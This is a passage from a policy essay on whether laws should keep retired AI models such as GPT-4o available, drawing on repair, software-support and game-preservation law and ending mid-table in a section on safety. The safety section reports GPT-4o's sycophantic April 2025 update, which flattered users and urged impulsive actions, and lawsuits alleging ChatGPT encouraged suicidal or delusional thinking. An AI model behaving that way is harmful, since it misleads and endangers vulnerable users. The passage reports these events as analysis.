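That could tie up a lot of computing capacity, which Anthropic gives as its reason for retiring models. Demand may not fade during the notice period either, since Kim's results suggest that many customers stay until the end. Providers could limit the burden by closing a deprecated model to new customers, as Microsoft already does 12 months after launch.

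If every provider set the retirement date at launch, as Microsoft does, a notice law would burden them little. It also wouldn't guarantee that models stay available for long, because a provider could release a model with a six-month expiry date and still comply. Customers would at least know the date before they built on the model. Notice duties for drugs don't guarantee continued supply either. American manufacturers discontinued 170 drugs in 2025, up from 106 in 2024, most often because of poor market conditions such as low profits, according to CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*.

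The most serious objection is that customers will ignore the notice, as most of Kim's developers did even when they had six months. A law that only lengthened the period would probably leave many customers just as late, while providers paid for the extra time. Brownouts and warnings in API responses might change that, but nobody has tested them on AI retirements. Providers see every request, so they could report how many customers were still using a model on its last day. If most were still using it after six months and repeated warnings, lawmakers would have good reason to shorten the period.

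## What do right-to-repair and end-of-support laws teach?

A notice period starts only after a provider has decided to withdraw a model, when customers already depend on it. Laws on phones, appliances and other devices apply earlier, from the time the product goes on sale. Right-to-repair laws require manufacturers to supply parts, tools and manuals so that owners can get products repaired for years. End-of-support laws set how long a manufacturer must provide software updates, or require it to tell buyers how long it will. Lawmakers could apply one of these ideas to AI fairly directly by requiring providers to state, at the time of sale, a date until which a model will remain available. Most of the other rules assume that customers have the product in their possession, but users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have a copy of the model.

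### Parts, tools and manuals

EU countries have had to apply the Repair Directive since 31 July 2026. Under Article 5 of the final text from the Council of the European Union, manufacturers must repair certain products when consumers ask, free or for a reasonable price, unless repair is impossible. They must sell spare parts at a price that "does not deter repair". They may not use contract terms or software locks to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason, such as protecting intellectual property.

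The duty covers only listed types of product, which include washing machines, dishwashers and phones, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EU imposes new repair obligations on manufacturers and sellers*. Separate rules for each product set how long the duty lasts. For instance, phone makers must keep batteries, screens and other parts available for seven years after they stop selling a model in the EU.

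Since July 2024, California's SB 244 has required manufacturers of electronics and appliances to provide parts, tools and documentation to owners and repair shops, and the statute sets how long they must do so. The Bureau of Household Goods and Services' *SB 244 Industry Advisory* lists the periods as three years for products with a wholesale price of $50 to $99.99 and seven years for those at $100 or more. LegiScan's copy of the enacted text, *CA SB244*, shows that both periods run from the date the manufacturer last made the model, even if the warranty expires sooner. Repair shops must get the same terms as the manufacturer's most favoured authorised repairer, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The statute excludes video game consoles, as the trade publication Resource Recycling notes.

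These laws are recent, and the early evidence from Europe is discouraging. Since June 2025, phone makers have had to publish repair instructions and spare-part prices on a free website and list the address in an EU product register. In *One Year Into EU Ecodesign Rules* (Opsomer, 2026), the campaign group Right to Repair Europe checked 2,334 phone records in the register. Only about 18% listed a website where the prices or instructions were easy to find. The field was blank in half of the records, and nearly 5% listed the shopping sites Temu or AliExpress. Some of these manufacturers had still given themselves the top grade for repairability.

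Opsomer works for iFixit, which sells spare parts, so he has an interest in stricter enforcement. The 18% also counts records, not phones sold, and big brands such as Apple and Samsung do publish their prices, though buyers have to click around to find them. But anyone can check whether a field is blank, and Opsomer points out that a computer could have detected thousands of blank fields automatically. He blames a lack of staff at national authorities. Price is another obstacle. Euronews' *Right to repair* (2026) reported in September that parts and services were still too expensive for many Europeans. The European Commission is consulting on easier repairs until 9 February 2027, according to *Commission launches consultation on easier product repairs* (2026), and may then propose further rules.

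### How long updates last

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. A manufacturer must fix security flaws throughout a "support period" that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The period must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter, as in the preamble's example of a contact-tracing app for a pandemic. At the time of purchase, buyers must be able to see the month and year support will end.

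Most of the Act does not apply yet. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, but the duties on support periods do not start until 11 December 2027. Even then, they will not cover products already on the market unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

An EU phone regulation already requires manufacturers that issue operating-system updates to keep them free for at least five years after they stop selling a model. The requirement applies to manufacturers "if they provide" updates, so a company that issues none could argue that it has broken no rule. The Cyber Resilience Act should largely close that gap for security updates.

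The UK requires manufacturers to disclose how long they will support a product but sets no minimum length. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act (PSTI), in force since April 2024, makers of consumer connected devices must publish the minimum period they will provide security updates, with an end date. A manufacturer could comply by offering one year of updates and publishing that period.

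In the United States, the FTC found that most companies did not tell buyers how long support would last. *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) covered 184 products, from light bulbs to blood glucose monitors. FTC staff spent up to three minutes on each product's web page and found no support period for 163 of them, or 88.6%. A Google search, also limited to three minutes, found nothing for 124. Two products' pages promised "lifetime" support, but elsewhere on the manufacturers' sites staff found that support for one would end in 2028 and that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021.

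Staff chose many of the products from reviewers' lists of recommended devices, so the survey is not a random sample. They also did not check manuals or terms of use, where some manufacturers may have put the information. Leaving those documents out seems a fair way to test what buyers know, since few people read a manual before buying a product.

The staff paper argued that failing to disclose a support period could break existing rules on warranties and on deceptive or unfair practices, but the paper created no new duty. In 2025, consumer groups including Consumer Reports published a model state law that would require manufacturers to state a support period and warn owners before it ends. Massachusetts legislators introduced similar bills.

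### Would any of this cover an AI model?

The Repair Directive would not cover AI models, because it applies to physical goods. The Cyber Resilience Act might partly cover a chatbot's phone app. If an app needs a remote service to work and the app's maker developed that service, the Act treats the service as part of the product. ChatGPT's app does not work without OpenAI's servers, so the Act may cover both from December 2027. An API looks more like a cloud service, which a different EU security law covers.

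Even for the app, OpenAI would have to fix security flaws, such as one that let strangers read a user's conversations, but it would not have to keep GPT-4o available. A provider could also justify a short support period by citing the preamble's point that some subscription software is no longer in use once the subscription ends.

### A phone and a hosted model compared

| | Phone or appliance | Device that needs its maker's server | Hosted AI model |
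|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The owner | The owner has the device, the maker has the server | The provider |
| Does it work without support? | Usually, though security gets worse | Partly or not at all | No |
| Can others maintain it? | Yes, with parts and manuals | Only if they can replace the server | Not without the weights |
| What has the customer paid? | Usually the full price at the start | The full price, sometimes plus a subscription | A monthly fee or a price per request |
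| How soon is it superseded? | Often within a year, but owners keep it for several | Much the same | Within months, and most models last 12 to 18 months |

The most important difference between a phone and a hosted model is who holds the product. Someone with an old phone can ignore the manufacturer, replace the battery and accept the security risk. Repair laws make that easier by opening the work to competitors, so the manufacturer does not have to do it all. A user of a hosted model has nothing to repair, because the provider holds the weights. A complete manual for GPT-4o and compatible chips would not help without them, and whether a provider should hand them over is a question about escrow.

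Keeping parts available for years also costs less than keeping models available. A battery costs little to store until someone orders it, but a provider has to keep chips ready to run a model whenever someone sends a request. If California's seven-year term ran from the day Anthropic retired the second version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the company would have to serve that model until October 2032. By then it would probably be serving dozens of retired models under the same rule.

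The difference in payment also weakens the case for a long support period. Someone who spends $800 on a phone loses much of that money if it stops working after a year, whereas a chat subscriber can stop paying next month. But developers may have spent far more on the software around a model than on the model itself, which is rarely true of phone owners. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to want a guaranteed life for the model, although they are also better able to ask for one before they start building.

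Some provisions of repair law still have useful equivalents. Customers who can download their conversations, instructions and fine-tuning data have better materials for setting up a replacement. The ban on obstructing repairs may also have an equivalent. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models, so a user who trained an open-weight model on their old GPT-4o conversations might worry about breaching those terms. Lawmakers could permit such training for personal use. The user would get an imitation at best, and providers would want firm limits to stop rivals from using the exception to copy their models.

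### Safe products can still change

People who want GPT-4o back want a model that behaves as it used to. Support laws instead aim to keep products secure, and a security update may change how a product works. The Cyber Resilience Act even lets a software maker stop fixing old versions if users can move to the latest one free of charge and without paying to adapt their equipment or other software.

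A similar rule for AI would not have helped GPT-4o's users in ChatGPT, who could switch to a newer model at no extra charge. It might have helped developers who had to rewrite and retest their code. Lawmakers could adapt the condition by letting a provider retire a model before its promised date if it pays customers' reasonable costs of switching.

The Act does give some protection to people who dislike change. Manufacturers must provide security fixes separately from new features where this is technically feasible, so that users don't have to accept a redesign to stay secure. This is harder with an AI model, because the same weights produce both its dangerous answers and its pleasant manner, and retraining it to fix the answers may alter the manner. When OpenAI reversed the overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, the fix also changed the model's personality. A provider can sometimes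 leave the weights alone and instead add a filter or send sensitive conversations to another model, but the #keep4o users also noticed when their conversations were sent elsewhere.

The Act also lets manufacturers keep public archives of old software if they warn users about the risks, but it doesn't require such archives.

### When the model is inside a device

Some physical products work only while a hosted model does. Moxie was a $799 robot that talked with children using a large language model in the cloud. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was running out of money and that the robots would stop working when the servers closed. It later released software that let owners keep the robots working by running a replacement server at home. But that server still sent the conversations to OpenAI's models, so the owners who used it now depended on when OpenAI retired those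 models.

Moxie lost its service because its maker failed, but a device could also stop working because a model is retired. For example, a talking toy sold in December 2026 might rely on a snapshot of GPT-4o mini that OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027, about three weeks after Christmas. If the toy company still maintains the toy, it can switch to another model with a small code change, and the child may notice only that the toy sounds different. If the company has closed or lost interest, the toy will stop talking when the snapshot is shut down.

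A repair law might get the family a new speaker for the toy, but not a new AI model. The Cyber Resilience Act would not help much either, even once it applies. It excludes cloud services that another company developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, which probably includes OpenAI's model. The toy company would have to keep its own software secure, but it could do that even if the toy no longer talked.

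Ordinary sales law gives a European family more protection. If a product needs a digital service to work and the contract includes that service, the shop is normally liable for at least two years if the service stops, even when another company supplies it. In the United States, the FTC staff paper suggests that advertising a feature and then failing to provide the updates it needs could be deceptive. Buyers of a talking toy, like owners of Nest's Revolv hub, therefore have a stronger claim than chat subscribers.

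### A date at the time of sale

When a model goes on sale, its provider could state that it will remain available until at least a given date, such as January 2028. Anthropic's "not sooner than" dates already come close, but the company can change them. A law could make such a date binding, so that the provider could move it later but could move it earlier only under a safety exception or a government order.

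Customers should see the date before they commit. Developers should see it beside the model's name and price, and chat app users should see it in the model menu and on the subscription page. The FTC's survey is a good reason to require a month and year and to ban phrases like "lifetime support". Europe's phone register is a good reason to have providers enter the date in a public database that rejects blank fields, since the authorities may never check the entries by hand.

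Providers should probably choose the length of the support period themselves. Five years would be too long for products that their makers replace every few months. The EU's alternative, the time people can be expected to use a product, would be circular. People use a model for about a year partly because providers withdraw it then, so a provider could cite its own short timetable as proof of what users expect.

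The risk is that every provider will promise as little as possible. Phone makers offer some hope that they won't. Google promised seven years of updates for its Pixel 8 in 2023, and Samsung matched it for the Galaxy S24 a few months later, before the EU's phone rules applied. But phone buyers pay hundreds of dollars at once, so they have reason to ask how long the phone will last. Chat subscribers may care much less, and providers may all settle on one year. Even then, a hospital or a research team could see which models to avoid, or pay extra for a later retirement date.

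A provider that advertises a particular model to sell annual plans should promise to keep the model available until after those plans end, or offer a refund for the remaining months when it retires the model. A company that sells a device should state how long its AI functions will work. It could promise a later date than its model supplier does only if it accepted the duty to find a replacement. The replacement would have to perform the functions advertised on the box, but it would not need to have the same voice.

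The date would set a minimum life, and the provider would still have to give notice before withdrawing the model. Suppose a provider releases a model in January 2027, promises to keep it available until January 2028, and decides in March 2028 to withdraw it. With six months' notice, the model would stay available until September 2028. To withdraw it in January 2028, the provider would have to announce that by July 2027.

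## What do abandonware exemptions and game-preservation campaigns teach?

Some video games stop working when the publisher switches off a server, even for people who have the disc. These games are more like hosted AI models than phones or washing machines are, because the company keeps part of the product and can withdraw it. American copyright rules let owners and museums get some of these games running again. Campaigners in Europe and California have asked for laws that would make publishers leave games playable. The copyright rules would do almost nothing for users of a retired AI model. The campaigners' proposals would do more, but lawmakers have so far rejected them.

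### Permission to break a digital lock

Many old games are "abandonware", software whose owner no longer sells or supports it but still holds the copyright. Some have a digital lock, such as a check with the publisher's server that the copy is genuine. Once the server shuts down, the check fails and the game won't start. Section 1201 of US copyright law, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, generally makes it illegal to bypass such a lock, even for someone who bought the game.

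Congress also let the Librarian of Congress relax the ban. Every three years the Librarian, advised by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, can exempt particular kinds of work for the next three years. Petitioners must show that the ban will probably stop people from using those works in ways that don't infringe copyright. In 2015 the Librarian exempted games whose login servers had closed, and has renewed that exemption repeatedly, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

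The current version, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024), gives owners and institutions different permissions:

| Who | Which games | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who lawfully acquired the game | Games that used a now-closed server to check the copy, if players need no other content from it | Copy and modify the game to play it on their own computer or console, or on several linked locally |
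| A library, archive or museum open to the public or to outside researchers | The same games, and games for which it also has a copy of the server's code | Restore the game to a playable form for preservation, without commercial gain and only on its premises |
| The same institutions | Games that never needed a server and are no longer reasonably available to buy | The same |

A server counts as closed when the publisher has announced the end of support and ended it, or after six months without support. The exemption doesn't let owners restore online play, and it doesn't help with a game whose maps or story were on the publisher's server. Owners also need some technical skill, because the exemption lifts the ban on breaking locks but not the separate ban on distributing tools to break them.

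In 2024 libraries and archives asked for permission to let researchers play preserved games remotely. The Video Game History Foundation had supported the request for three years, according to its *Statement on the DMCA 2024 triennial review ruling* (2024). Industry groups objected that people would use remote access to play for fun. The Register of Copyrights recommended refusing, because the petitioners had not shown that off-site play would be lawful and because such play might harm the market for older games. The Librarian of Congress agreed, although the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had backed the request. infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office Rejects DMCA Exemption to Support Game Preservation* (2024) includes an industry statement welcoming the decision and calling the current level of preservation "appropriate".

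A scholar who wants to study one of these games therefore has to travel to the institution that holds it. But a library may give remote access to other software, such as an abandoned word processor, to one person at a time for each copy it owns, as long as it has no notice that the software will be used for anything other than study or research.

For the next round, the Register announced plans on 28 October 2026 to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The games exemption should therefore last until October 2030. The office has also opened ten classes of new or disputed exemptions for comment. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and final replies are due by 22 March.

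### Users of a hosted model have nothing to unlock

An exemption protects someone who repairs a game from legal trouble but doesn't require the publisher to help, so it is useful only to people who already have a copy. ChatGPT subscribers never had a copy of GPT-4o. OpenAI also doesn't need a digital lock to keep them from the model, because it can stop answering their requests. Breaking into the company's computers to take the weights would be a crime regardless of the exemptions.

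The Copyright Office came to much the same conclusion about AI in 2024. Researchers had asked for an exemption to bypass safeguards on AI services, such as account checks, to study biased or otherwise harmful output. The Register narrowed the request to generative AI that companies host online and recommended refusing it. She found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them. The same reasoning applies even more clearly to a retired model, because the company no longer runs it.

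Two petitions in the current round also show why having a copy matters. Anime fans lost the digital copies that came with their discs when the streaming service Funimation closed in April 2024. Van der Sar reports in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* that one petitioner wants disc owners to be able to make a replacement from the disc. Another also wants permission to bypass the locks on streaming services, because shows disappear from them without warning. Bypassing the locks could work for a film, since a stream delivers the whole film to the viewer, but an AI service delivers only answers. A user could save millions of them and still not have the model.

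Section 1201 could matter more for a talking toy that depends on a hosted model. If the toy's maker has closed, the owner might have to break a digital lock to connect it to a different model. An existing exemption allows owners to repair consumer devices, but it defines "repair" as making the device work to its original specifications again. It is unclear whether a toy with a new model and personality would qualify. A petitioner could ask the Copyright Office to settle this, which would place no burden on AI providers.

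### The campaign to keep games playable

In 2024 the French publisher Ubisoft shut down The Crew, an online racing game. Buyers lost access even to the single-player campaign (Gamereactor, *US Proposal Could Require Offline Modes Before Servers Shut Down*, 2026). The shutdown angered players, and that year the YouTuber Ross Scott launched a movement called Stop Killing Games.

The French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir took the dispute to court on 31 March 2026, according to *Stop Killing Videogames*, a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026). A judgment could give some idea of how far existing consumer law protects people whose game stops working.

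The movement's supporters also sought a new law through a European citizens' initiative. The European Commission must respond to such a petition if it gets a million valid signatures, but the Commission doesn't have to propose legislation. "Stop Destroying Videogames" collected 1,294,188 valid signatures and met the required thresholds in 24 member states, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced assessment for European Citizens’ Initiative “Stop Destroying Videogames”* (2026).

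The organisers asked publishers to leave games playable when they stop supporting them. They did not ask publishers to hand over their intellectual property or to spend money on a game after closing it, and they wanted the rule to apply only to future games. A developer could then plan for a game's closure from the start, which is usually cheaper than rebuilding the game later.

The European Commission refused on 16 June 2026, concluding in its *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens’ Initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026) that such a duty "would not be proportionate". It said that copyright owners may decide how others use their work and when a licence ends. Games can also contain brands and other material that belongs to third parties, and the server software may include trade secrets that customers never received. The Commission also mentioned the cost of engineering,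 testing and renewing licences, in an industry where 26% of European developers had been laid off within a year. It added that players might be less safe on servers that the publisher no longer controlled.

Some press coverage made the duty sound legally impossible. Techdirt's *stop killing games* page, which collects the technology blog's posts on the campaign, quotes a news report that copyright rules "prevent" the Commission from imposing it. The Commission was more cautious in its reply, saying that a duty would risk harming these rights and that lawmakers would have to balance them against consumers' interests. A future Commission could strike the balance differently.

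The Commission proposed a voluntary code of conduct for shutting down games instead of a law. The code might include clearer labels in online shops and partnerships with museums, and the Commission gave itself until the end of 2026 to begin talks with the industry and others. But it said in the same reply that few publishers now take steps to keep games playable, and that players more often do it by building their own servers. A voluntary code would have to change what most publishers do. AI providers already have voluntary retirement policies, and OpenAI weakened its own in 2026, so a similar code for AI would add little unless someone outside the companies could enforce it.

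By 25 June, the campaigners had turned to amending the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, according to Techdirt's *ross scott* page. If they succeed and the amendment covers digital services in general, it could apply to AI as well as games.

Most of the Commission's reasons would be stronger arguments against a duty to hand over AI models. Weights are trade secrets too, and a retired model may reveal more about its maker's current products than an old racing game does. The campaigners also have arguments that AI users mostly lack. Many players paid the full price in advance, and a game is a creative work that people may want to study as they study films. Researchers could make a similar case for preserving an important AI model somewhere, but that wouldn't justify giving every subscriber a copy.

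### Refunds under existing EU law

The Commission also says in its reply that, under the Digital Content Directive, a publisher may be in breach if it closes a game sooner than buyers could reasonably expect. In its view, those buyers can end the contract and claim back part of the price. If someone pays in advance for five years and the publisher stops after four, the publisher owes them a refund for the fifth.

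Most game purchases have no end date, so a court would have to decide how long the buyer could expect the game to last. It would consider how the publisher marketed the game, how long similar games normally stay available and how long this one did. The refund should also cover in-game purchases that end with the game and any unspent game currency. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on any of this, and the Commission's view does not bind it. The Commission plans to report by the end of 2026 on how the directive applies to discontinued digital services.

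Consumer groups told the Commission that players mainly want to keep their games, not to receive compensation. Many #keep4o protesters felt the same about GPT-4o. The groups also pointed out that some single-player games go online only to check that the copy is genuine, and a publisher could easily remove that check. Hosted AI models offer no such easy cases, because they run entirely on the provider's servers.

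### California's AB 1921

Assembly Member Chris Ward introduced the Protect Our Games Act, AB 1921, in February 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1921* (2026) has the text as amended on 23 June. A publisher would have to give players 60 days' notice before ending services that a game needs for "ordinary use", meaning its core features as advertised. The publisher would post the notice in the game and on its website, and list the closing date, the features players would lose, any known security risks, and how to keep playing or get a refund.

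On the closing date, the publisher would have to provide at least one of the following:

- a version of the game that works without the publisher's services
- a patch that makes the player's existing copy work without them
- the documentation players need to run their own server
- the server software itself
- a refund.

It would also have to stop selling any version that depended on the closed services. Only the state's attorney general and district attorneys could sue. The law would cover only games that first went on sale, or returned to sale, in 2028 or later.

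The June amendments made the bill less demanding. They moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028 and changed the refund from the full price paid to the highest price the publisher had charged in the game's last twelve months. Someone who paid $60 for a game that sold for no more than $10 in its last year could get only $10. A publisher planning a closure could reduce its refunds by cutting the game's price a year ahead.

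The Assembly passed the bill on 27 May by 43 votes to 16, but it failed in a Senate committee on 29 June. LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026) records four votes in favour, three against and four abstentions. The bill needed six votes, a majority of the committee's eleven members. LegiScan labels the vote "PASS" in its list of roll calls, which may be why Rodriguez-Amat wrongly reports that the committee passed the bill, but the legislative history on the same page lists it as "Failed passage".

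The committee agreed to allow another vote, but there is no sign that it held one. The bill tracker run by the news organisation CalMatters (2026) still lists the failed vote as the last action, although the site is already moving to the 2027–2028 session. Supporters would now need to introduce a new bill. In October Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York, announced a federal bill that would require the FTC to write rules protecting people's ability to keep playing the games they buy. He had not yet introduced it when Gamereactor reported the plan.

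### The industry's objections

The Entertainment Software Association (ESA), the American game industry's trade body, opposed AB 1921. In *Misguided California bill would harm video game makers, players*, its president, Pierre-Louis (2026), argued that publishers would have to run a game indefinitely, rebuild it or refund everyone in full. He wrote that an online game costs nearly as much to run for a small audience as for a large one, and that money spent on old games can't go to new ones. He also pointed out that nearly two-thirds of American game software companies have fewer than ten employees.

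His article appeared two weeks before the June amendments. By the end of the month, a publisher could have complied by giving players its server software or refunding a recent price, so the bill did not require any game to last forever. His concern about small companies is more persuasive, because even a reduced refund could be a serious cost for a studio that closes a game because it has run out of money.

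The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit used the online shooter Destiny 2 to show what keeping a complex game playable could involve. Its maker, Bungie, would have to pass account data to millions of players, release its server software and its methods for matching opponents, rewrite the game to run without Bungie's services, and test the result. Licences for music or actors' likenesses might expire anyway. The firm also suggested that forcing a company to disclose its software could raise constitutional objections, citing the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. A publisher could have avoided all this by refunding players instead, but they would then have lost the game.

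Campaigners reply that players are willing to do the work if publishers let them. The two sides disagree about whether that would be legitimate. Techdirt's *ESA Lobbying Against ‘Stop Killing Games’* (2026) reports that the ESA, in lobbying against the bill, described private Minecraft servers as illegal piracy. Techdirt rejects that description and has the stronger argument, since Minecraft's own maker offers server software for players to download.

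### The same remedies for a retired model

AB 1921 covered only games, and a version for AI would need a different scope. The bill excluded free games and subscriptions that offer access only while the customer pays. Frankfurt Kurnit warned that these exclusions would encourage publishers to switch to those business models, which AI companies already use for most chatbot access.

The phrase "ordinary use" would also be a problem in an AI bill, because ChatGPT kept its core features after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. To cover such a removal, the bill would have to treat each model as a separate product.

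Even with those changes, most of the remedies would not work as they do for games:

| Remedy in AB 1921 | For a closed game | For a retired AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days' notice | Players can finish the game or stop buying extras | Works equally well |
| A version that works without the company | Runs on the player's computer or console | Means giving users the weights, which for large models need far more powerful hardware than most people own |
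| A patch | Removes the need for the server | Users have no model to patch, though a patched app could connect to a different one |
| Documentation for a private server | Helps players rebuild the server | Cannot replace the weights |
| Server software | Players run it themselves | Again means handing over the weights |
| A refund | Returns some or all of a one-off price | Returns little to someone who pays monthly |

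Documentation helps players because they still have the game itself, with its artwork, rules and characters, and need only a server that responds as the old one did. With only documentation, users of a retired AI model would have to train a new one at enormous cost, and it would behave differently.

Releasing server software is the closest match to releasing a model's weights. Under AB 1921, software that needed better hardware than the original game counted as a remedy only if the publisher had told buyers so and they could reasonably get that hardware. Giving ordinary subscribers the weights of a large model would usually fail that test. A university or hosting company might have the equipment, so a law that relied on this remedy would have to let someone else run the model for users. Rival AI companies also have the equipment, which gives providers a strong reason to resist releasing the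 weights.

Among protections for game players, advance notice would need the fewest changes to apply to AI models. The Commission says EU rules on unfair commercial practices require a publisher to tell consumers once it decides to close a game, because they might otherwise keep spending money on it. The same reasoning would apply to annual plans for a chatbot. But outsiders would find it hard to prove when a company made its decision, so a law would still need a fixed minimum notice period.

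Refunds would be most useful where a customer has paid a large sum in advance. Businesses that fine-tune a model often pay a one-off training charge, and they lose the result when the provider retires the underlying model. A law could extend the Commission's approach to these businesses, although the present EU rules protect only consumers. If a firm paid $2,000 to fine-tune a model that the provider had said would last two years, and the provider retired it after one, the firm would get $1,000 back. It would still have to pay to adapt its software to another model.

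## How risky is it to keep an older model in service?

Keeping an older AI model in service can be riskier than keeping a game playable for another ten years, which is unlikely to hurt anyone. The model continues to advise people, some of them in crisis, and its provider may have corrected its most harmful behavior only in later models. A rule that postpones retirement prolongs those risks, which depend on the model and on what would replace it.

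### Four different risks

| Risk | Example | What might help, short of retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour that the provider fixed only in a successor | The model misses signs that a user is suicidal | Sending sensitive messages to a newer model |
| Weaker resistance to misuse | A well-known trick makes the model explain how to commit a crime | Filters on requests and answers |
| Faults that nobody repairs | The provider fixes a new kind of attack only in its current models | A duty to keep maintaining the model |
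| Staff and monitoring spread over more models | Engineers must test each new safeguard on every model in service | More staff, or fewer models |

A user may knowingly accept the risk that an older model will behave harmfully, because that harm falls mainly on the user. Misuse mostly hurts other people, so a user's wish to keep the model is not enough to decide whether it should stay in service.

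There is some evidence that newer versions resist misuse better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI tested both with known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On prompts about non-violent crime, the August version gave unsafe answers 7.4% of the time and the October version 4.3%. The October version also did better on violence, sexual content, and abuse and disinformation.

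The other two risks are plausible, but providers have published little about them. Anthropic no longer updates its "legacy" models, though customers can still use them. A provider that has set a model's retirement date has little reason to pay for repairs. A company with twelve models in service may have to test a new safeguard twelve times, and no provider seems to have measured how much its monitoring worsens as the number of models grows.

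### GPT-4o's safety record

GPT-4o's best-known safety failure came from an update. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a version that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with people at the expense of truth or their interests. It also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

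The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

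In this case the older version was safer, and OpenAI could restore it quickly because the company still had it. So providers have a safety reason to keep a recent version ready for some time after replacing it, but that doesn't require them to keep every old model on sale.

GPT-4o also changed too often to have a single safety record. By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. The two snapshots left in the API predate the sycophantic update, so they may not share its faults.

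OpenAI later published comparisons between GPT-4o and its successor. In August 2025 it said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It updated GPT-5 in October and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new version with GPT-4o. These are the results from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

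| Type of difficult conversation | Responses rated | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

OpenAI chose the conversations and defined what counted as undesired, and it had an interest in showing that its new model was better. It also reported only relative reductions, so a 52% reduction could mean that undesired answers fell from 50 in every 100 to 24, or from 4 to about 2. The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Still, they preferred the newer model by a wide margin in all three areas.

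Even a rare failure can affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 500,000 people used GPT-4o in a given week and were typical of all users, that would be 750 people. But those who stayed with GPT-4o for its warmth may have been more likely than other users to turn to it when distressed.

### What the lawsuits allege

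The most serious allegations against GPT-4o are in lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful. They allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

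At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at 12. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o and all allege that it is a defective product.

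One of the cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. According to the suit, ChatGPT convinced him that he was a warrior with a divine purpose. A separate lawsuit over the same deaths is proceeding despite OpenAI's attempt to stop it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

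More people have sued since. Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleged in July 2026 that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking before a suicide attempt. Four more people or families sued on 14 October. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated cases at 33 on 1 December. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Coordination lets one judge handle questions the cases share, but it does not decide whether the allegations are true.

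Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, and their complaints go well beyond GPT-4o. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states argue OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent.

These cases may establish whether GPT-4o was defective and what OpenAI knew about it. They are less useful for comparing GPT-4o with newer models, because nobody knows how a newer model would have answered the same person. But a finding that GPT-4o was defective would be a strong reason not to make OpenAI keep serving it.

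### An outside comparison

Keeman and Keeman, who found no significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o and two smaller successors, also compared the models' safety. They used 14 scripts, eight about mental health and six about companionship, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. They sent every script to each model five times, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures. These are the average scores on four of them, with a weighted total for all six:

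| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
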